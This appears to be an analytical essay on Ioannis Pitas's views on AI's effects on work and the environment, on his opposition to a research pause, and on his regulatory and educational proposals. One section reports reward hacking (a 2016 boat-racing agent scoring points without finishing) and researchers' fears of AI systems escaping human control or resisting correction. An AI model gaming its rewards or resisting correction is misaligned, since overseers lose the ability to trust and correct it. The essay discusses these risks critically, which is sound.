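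The evidence so far is mixed. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits Pitas's remark about lower-level intellectual work, since beginners do much of it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or working hours by 2024, and that users saved only about 3% of their time on average. That is a productivity gain, but hardly a "very positive" one, though today's AI systems can do much more than those of 2024.

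The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026) describes AI as automating some tasks and helping with or redefining others. In *The real danger of AI is not just unemployment, it's inequality*, the foundation's director, Pilvi Torsti, writes that AI is not yet destroying jobs at scale and that few roles face a high risk of full automation. She worries more about inequality. This is also a problem for Pitas's forecast, because AI could raise average income while many workers lose out, and he doesn't say whether he would count that as positive.

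Economists and AI researchers disagree about how AI will affect work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides them into the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient, who expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited, who expect more new opportunities than losses. Pitas's 2023 forecast belongs with the excited. His emphasis on the medium to long run also partly resembles the view of the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides. Politis' *AI is changing work but not as we fear* reports a lecture in which Pissarides argues that technology transforms work without abolishing it, and that large gains must wait for training, investment and new ways of organising firms. Past technologies support his argument, but the alarmed can reply that none of those technologies could do the full range of office work. Three years is too short a time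 to judge Pitas's forecast.

### The environment and the "law of complexity"

Pitas has said little in public about his conclusions on the subjects of Part D. Efi P's list includes the questions of whether geoengineering can control the climate and whether humanity can progress without energy-intensive technology, but the answers aren't public. Pitas doesn't answer them in his December 2023 lecture on AI's societal and environmental impact, which Aristotle University of Thessaloniki keeps in its online archive. The slides have two pages on the environment, both about his "law of complexity", and the May 2024 version drops the environment from the outline.

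In his lecture of November 2023, Pitas goes slightly further and suggests using neural networks to predict the weather, which normally requires solving difficult equations. This was a good example, since in February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one, and the AI model was better on many measures. Other subjects in Part D may be harder for AI. For the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Conclusions and recommendations*, 15 to 23 experts assessed each of several environmental fields. They rated AI as relatively mature for understanding the Earth system, fresh water and cities, but found that some other fields lacked data.

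Whether geoengineering is possible depends on whether the question is about cooling the planet or controlling its climate. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet by about half a degree for a year or so, and aircraft could probably do the same. Controlling the climate would also mean deciding where rain falls, which nobody knows how to do.

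In the 2025 article Πήτας describes the law of complexity as the exponential and lawlike growth of complexity in life and society. His lectures trace a sequence from atoms through DNA, cells and organisms to colonies and networks. Pitas also models any complex system, such as an organism or a brain, with the same kind of function he uses for machine learning:

y = f(x, W)

In biology, x is an external trigger, W is the genes and y is the organism's traits. Evolution adds a small random change N to the genes, giving y′ = f(x, W + N), and the changes that suit the environment survive. The model describes natural selection fairly well, but nothing in it makes complexity increase. Through this same process, cave fish have lost their eyes and many parasites have lost whole organs.

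Pitas also sees a contrast with the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder cannot decrease in an isolated system. There is no conflict, because the Earth is not isolated. It receives concentrated energy from the sun and radiates heat into space, so order can grow locally. The loss of Greek and Roman knowledge in the early Middle Ages, his favourite historical warning, is a more serious difficulty. If society in western Europe became simpler for centuries, social complexity doesn't always increase. Pitas may be unsure of his own law about social complexity, since it was among the open questions at a workshop he organised at Aristotle University of Thessaloniki in July 2025.

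Pitas says that machine learning is the only way to cope with the growing volume of data, but also that it uses so much energy that its sustainability is at risk. If both are true, humanity cannot progress without energy-intensive technology, at least for now. He takes some comfort from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But total energy use also depends on the number of computations. If that number doubles every year and the energy per computation halves every two years, total use still grows by about 41% a year.

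In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films, but the agency named AI as the most important reason for the growth.

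Intelligence doesn't have to use so much energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. AI can also save energy in particular jobs. The European weather centre says its AI model needs about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based one. Whether such savings reduce total consumption depends on how many more forecasts and other computations people then run.

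## What rules does Pitas want for AI, and why does he oppose a pause in research?

Pitas opposes any halt to AI research but wants governments to regulate what companies do with the results. He argued for this position in the spring of 2023, in opinion articles and an interview that refer readers to the books, and repeated most of his arguments in later lectures. In the EM360Tech version, he says that participants at the 2021 AI Mellontology meeting had already discussed several of his proposals and that the books include them.

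### The towers of AIcity

In his May 2023 Euronews article, Pitas describes the state of generative AI through a parable about a rich city. Its builders, the "AImasons", start with houses and move on to high-rises and then skyscrapers, using much the same techniques throughout. Thousands of people live in these "AI towers of Babel", but no mason understands why the towers work so well, and cracks keep appearing "at an alarming rate". The masons wonder whether they have already passed the safe height. The owners worry about who will pay if a tower falls and how to outsmart the competition, while the government is busy with other problems.

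The parable supports much of his opponents' case. If nobody could explain why a cracked tower was still standing, most residents would want the masons to stop adding floors until someone had inspected it. Pitas wants the masons to keep building while they study the tower faster. He could reply that stopping work on the new floors would not help people living on the old ones, and this is close to his best argument against a pause.

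### The case for a pause and the case against

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Grigorios Tsoumakas, an associate professor at Pitas's university.

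The signatories argued that companies were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the companies did not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In Euronews, Pitas calls the proposal a ban on AI research, but the signatories said they did not want to pause all AI development. They wanted researchers to keep making existing systems safer and easier to interpret.

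Pitas's main objection is that humanity needs AI to cope with a more complex world. Even if that is true, it is a weak argument against a six-month delay, since a town that needs a bridge can still wait for an engineer to check the drawings. On a Carnegie Council podcast, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, rejects the wider idea that AI is inevitable and argues that technology reflects human decisions about what to build. The letter's signatories gave examples of technologies that society had paused, such as human cloning. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because cloning people was never expected to be nearly as profitable as AI.

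His geopolitical objection is stronger. A pause would work only if rival countries joined it and could check on each other. The signatories asked for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", but did not explain how an inspector would find a secret training run abroad. Pitas's proposed register under international law also needs rivals to cooperate, but a country gives up less by declaring a system than by not building it. Governments would probably still leave out their military systems.

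Pitas also thinks the letter targeted the wrong stage. The harms he fears most, deception and crime, come from systems people can already use, and a pause in training would have left ChatGPT running. He told Stewart that a partial slowdown in deployment could give regulators time to react, but doubted that it would "offer much". He was more favourable in his December 2023 lecture, saying that deployment should be regulated and "can be temporarily delayed". Distinguishing between training and deployment makes sense as long as a system is harmless until its release, but not if thieves copy it first or it does damage while the company is testing it or using it internally.

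Finally, Pitas objects to the letter's "melodramatic tone". The signatories did ask whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But a dramatic warning can still be correct, and Pitas himself warns of "AI bombs" and of social collapse if AI and education fail.

### Does "technophobia" answer the scientists?

Pitas divides technophobia into the layman's and the scientist's. He says ordinary people fear AI because they cannot understand it and because machines appear intelligent and even sentient. He describes scientific technophobia as a recent trend of "scientists fearing the unknown" and says it "leads nowhere". His main example is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In Euronews, Pitas is gentler, calling the scientists' concerns legitimate and adding that "they are humans themselves".

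This may explain why a scientist is afraid, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A critic could explain Pitas's optimism by his long career in AI, and that wouldn't refute him either. One of Hinton's reasons was that thousands of copies of a model can share what each has learned almost at once, which human brains cannot do. To answer him, Pitas would need to show that this advantage is small or that people can control a system that has it. Instead, he concedes that nobody knows why LLMs work so well or whether they have a limit.

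His comparison with nuclear weapons also weakens his case against a pause. Pitas says the only similar case he can recall is scientists' criticism of the bomb during the Cold War, and that humanity "luckily" dealt with those concerns rather satisfactorily. Governments responded to these reasonable fears partly by restricting development. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, and in 1963 they agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The comparison does support his point about geopolitics, since a nuclear explosion is much easier to detect from abroad than a training run.

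Others have used the same comparison to argue for limits. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper favouring regulation, quotes the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cites a 2025 initiative for global "red lines" on AI.

### Systems with goals nobody intended

Some researchers fear what AI might do by itself. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. He worries, among other things, that training rewards models for what people can measure, which is not always what people want. Hinton has warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. In September 2026 the Thessaloniki news site TyposThes reported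 that Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at MIT, considers unpredictable behaviour by AI a real danger already.

Training went wrong in this way in 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained a program to race boats in a video game but rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the race. Christiano fears the same failure in a system capable enough to resist correction.

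Pitas's articles and lectures barely discuss the problem of unintended goals. The risks he names are mostly things people do with AI, such as deceiving citizens, committing crimes and cheating in exams. In his 2025 article, he lists AI's disadvantages as its need for large amounts of data and energy, poor explainability, bias, the technophobia it causes, and fake news that undermines democracy. He comes closest to the problem when he attributes some of ChatGPT's invented answers to the rewards used in training. This is a small-scale version of the boat race, but he discusses it only as a cause of wrong answers. His distinction between training and deployment therefore does not address Christiano's worry about what training itself produces.

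Opponents of a pause also have newer arguments. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI, along with systems with listed "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Drafters of any pause face this problem, because they have to define the dangerous systems before anyone has built them, and a cautious definition will include useful ones. This is a good reason to draft narrowly, but it doesn't show that a well-drafted pause would be wrong, and neither does Pitas's case.

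### The register, the notice and the EU AI Act

Pitas wants international law to require every AI system to be listed in an "AI system register". He also wants systems to notify people when they are talking to an AI or using its output, and not to claim human qualities they lack, such as love. He calls these solutions simple and says they would build trust and reduce technophobia.

Two of the three ideas were already in European draft law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a public database of high-risk systems and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. When the European Parliament passed the Act in 2024, Pitas praised the database in a Greek news-agency article carried by Parianos Typos and said his academy, AIDA, had proposed one long before. His proposals add wider coverage and a basis in international law to the European rules.

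| Pitas's proposal | Nearest rule in the EU AI Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all AI systems | Providers must register most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in an EU database | Due in August 2026; postponed to December 2027 for most listed uses |
| Notice that the user faces an AI | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | In application since 2 August 2026 |
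| No claims to human feelings | No direct equivalent | None |

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in *Taming the AI* (2025) by the European Federation of Data Protection Officers (EFDPO). In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the rules to the later date. Once it opens, the database will be much smaller than the register Pitas wants, because a general chatbot is not high-risk in itself. Companies that make general-purpose models have separately had to document their models and be transparent about them since August 2025.

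The notice is easy to add and hard to object to, but it only helps people who would be more careful if they knew they were talking to a machine, and fraudsters will not display it. The rule on feelings is harder to write. A chatbot playing Juliet has to say "I love you", so the law would have to separate fiction from sincere claims. It would also have to assume that no machine has feelings, which is plausible today but nobody knows how to prove.

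Pitas has doubts about the AI Act because it ranks systems by risk, which he says nobody can define objectively or measure, especially without data. He told To Vima that the law classifies a system for choosing job candidates as high-risk, but not one for choosing romantic partners. He expects companies to challenge such classifications in court, and says that if the Commission loses even one case, "the AI Act will collapse".

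The inconsistency is a fair point, but the prediction is much too strong. The Act lists high-risk uses by name, so a company will usually dispute whether its product is on the list, and winning would exempt that product without striking down the law. Fereniki Panagopoulou, a constitutional lawyer interviewed for the news-agency article, had the opposite concern, that some harmful systems may escape adequate rules because it is extremely difficult to list every threatening use in advance.

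The Act already follows Pitas's principle in one respect. Lilian Mitrou, a professor of data protection law, explained in the same article that the Act exempts research projects but covers whatever researchers later put on the market. Pitas still worries about overregulation. He says the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, makes it hard for universities to collect research data, and he would rather reward good conduct than punish bad conduct. Yet he told To Vima that America's move away from regulating AI is dangerous, because governments made the same mistake with social media.

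Pitas also proposes that parliaments and governments should have "the first word" on AI research with far-reaching social effects, ahead of companies and individual scientists. The signatories of the pause letter likewise objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But in the December 2023 lecture Pitas says that political, ethical and regulatory concerns "cannot and should not stop AI research", even though parliaments cannot really decide unless they are free to choose a pause.

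### Opening the technology

Pitas wants companies to open their key AI technologies and at least part of their data, because universities can no longer afford to build the largest systems and so the people best placed to explain them cannot examine them. He says that image-recognition networks worked for a couple of years before scientists understood why, and that this understanding led to generative AI. This history is doubtful. Generative adversarial networks, the early image generators he has in mind, appeared in 2014, and researchers still disagree about why deep networks work so well. But his general point is sound, because it is very hard for outsiders to check a system without access to it.

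The same openness helps criminals. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, has published the weights (learned parameters) of several of its Kimi models, and anyone who has them can run and retrain the models. A developer can try to limit misuse by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. But a user could try to add it back through further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

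Companies could share their research without making model weights public. Pitas suggests patents and obligatory licences, under which a company would publish its method and let others use it for a fee, and he told Stewart that companies could open their research to universities. Giving vetted researchers access would serve his scientific purpose with less risk than letting anyone download the weights. He also wants companies to be compensated for "any profit loss", but doesn't say how much they should receive or who should pay. This could be very expensive for taxpayers, and it seems at odds with his call in the December 2022 lecture to break up monopolies.

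### Morphosis

Pitas told Stewart that the "true solution" to the risks is an overhaul of education everywhere. He calls the aim morphosis, an ancient Greek word for forming the ideal citizen. In *AI and Education Sciences* (Pitas, 2024), he contrasts this with schooling that only trains people in skills. He wants citizens with critical thinking, precise language, imagination and emotional intelligence, and recommends more mathematics and more classical studies. Schools at every level could teach basic ideas of AI such as similarity and classification. He warns that a society where a third of people understand and benefit from science, while the rest become poor and technophobic, is "not sustainable".

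Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Between Fear and Magic*, Papakostas and Tzomaka treat public understanding of AI as a matter of democracy. Adorni (2025) wants teachers and students to become "algorithmic citizens" who help shape the AI systems they use, and worries about cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a machine.

Pitas insists that learning takes effort and even pain, and asks whether fun is enough to educate anyone. An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 as a help in mathematics practice among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, supports him. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

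That experiment measured schoolwork, while morphosis is supposed to protect citizens from deception. A closer test is a 2020 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, who gave people short tips for spotting false news. The tips made Americans and highly educated Indians better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, but had no measurable effect in a mostly rural Indian sample. So teaching can help, but it may not help the people Pitas is most worried about. It is also slow, since a child who started school at six when Pitas wrote his articles will turn eighteen in about 2035.

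Pitas proposes that universities create departments of "Mind and Social Science and Engineering" in arts faculties and "Bio-Science and Engineering" in health faculties. Engineers would have to study ethics and law, and every degree would include compulsory mathematics and computer science. He thinks the humanities face the greatest pressure from AI and need these skills most. A cheaper alternative is an "X+AI" degree, in which a history student, for example, takes AI as a minor. His list for the minor has eight courses, from mathematical analysis to natural language processing. They would take most of a year, and the early ones would be hard for students who gave up mathematics at school.

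The Greek computer scientist Yannis Ioannidis told Athens Voice in August 2026 that universities must change within one or two years. A university could put together an "X+AI" minor from existing courses in that time, but a new department would first need approval, money and staff.
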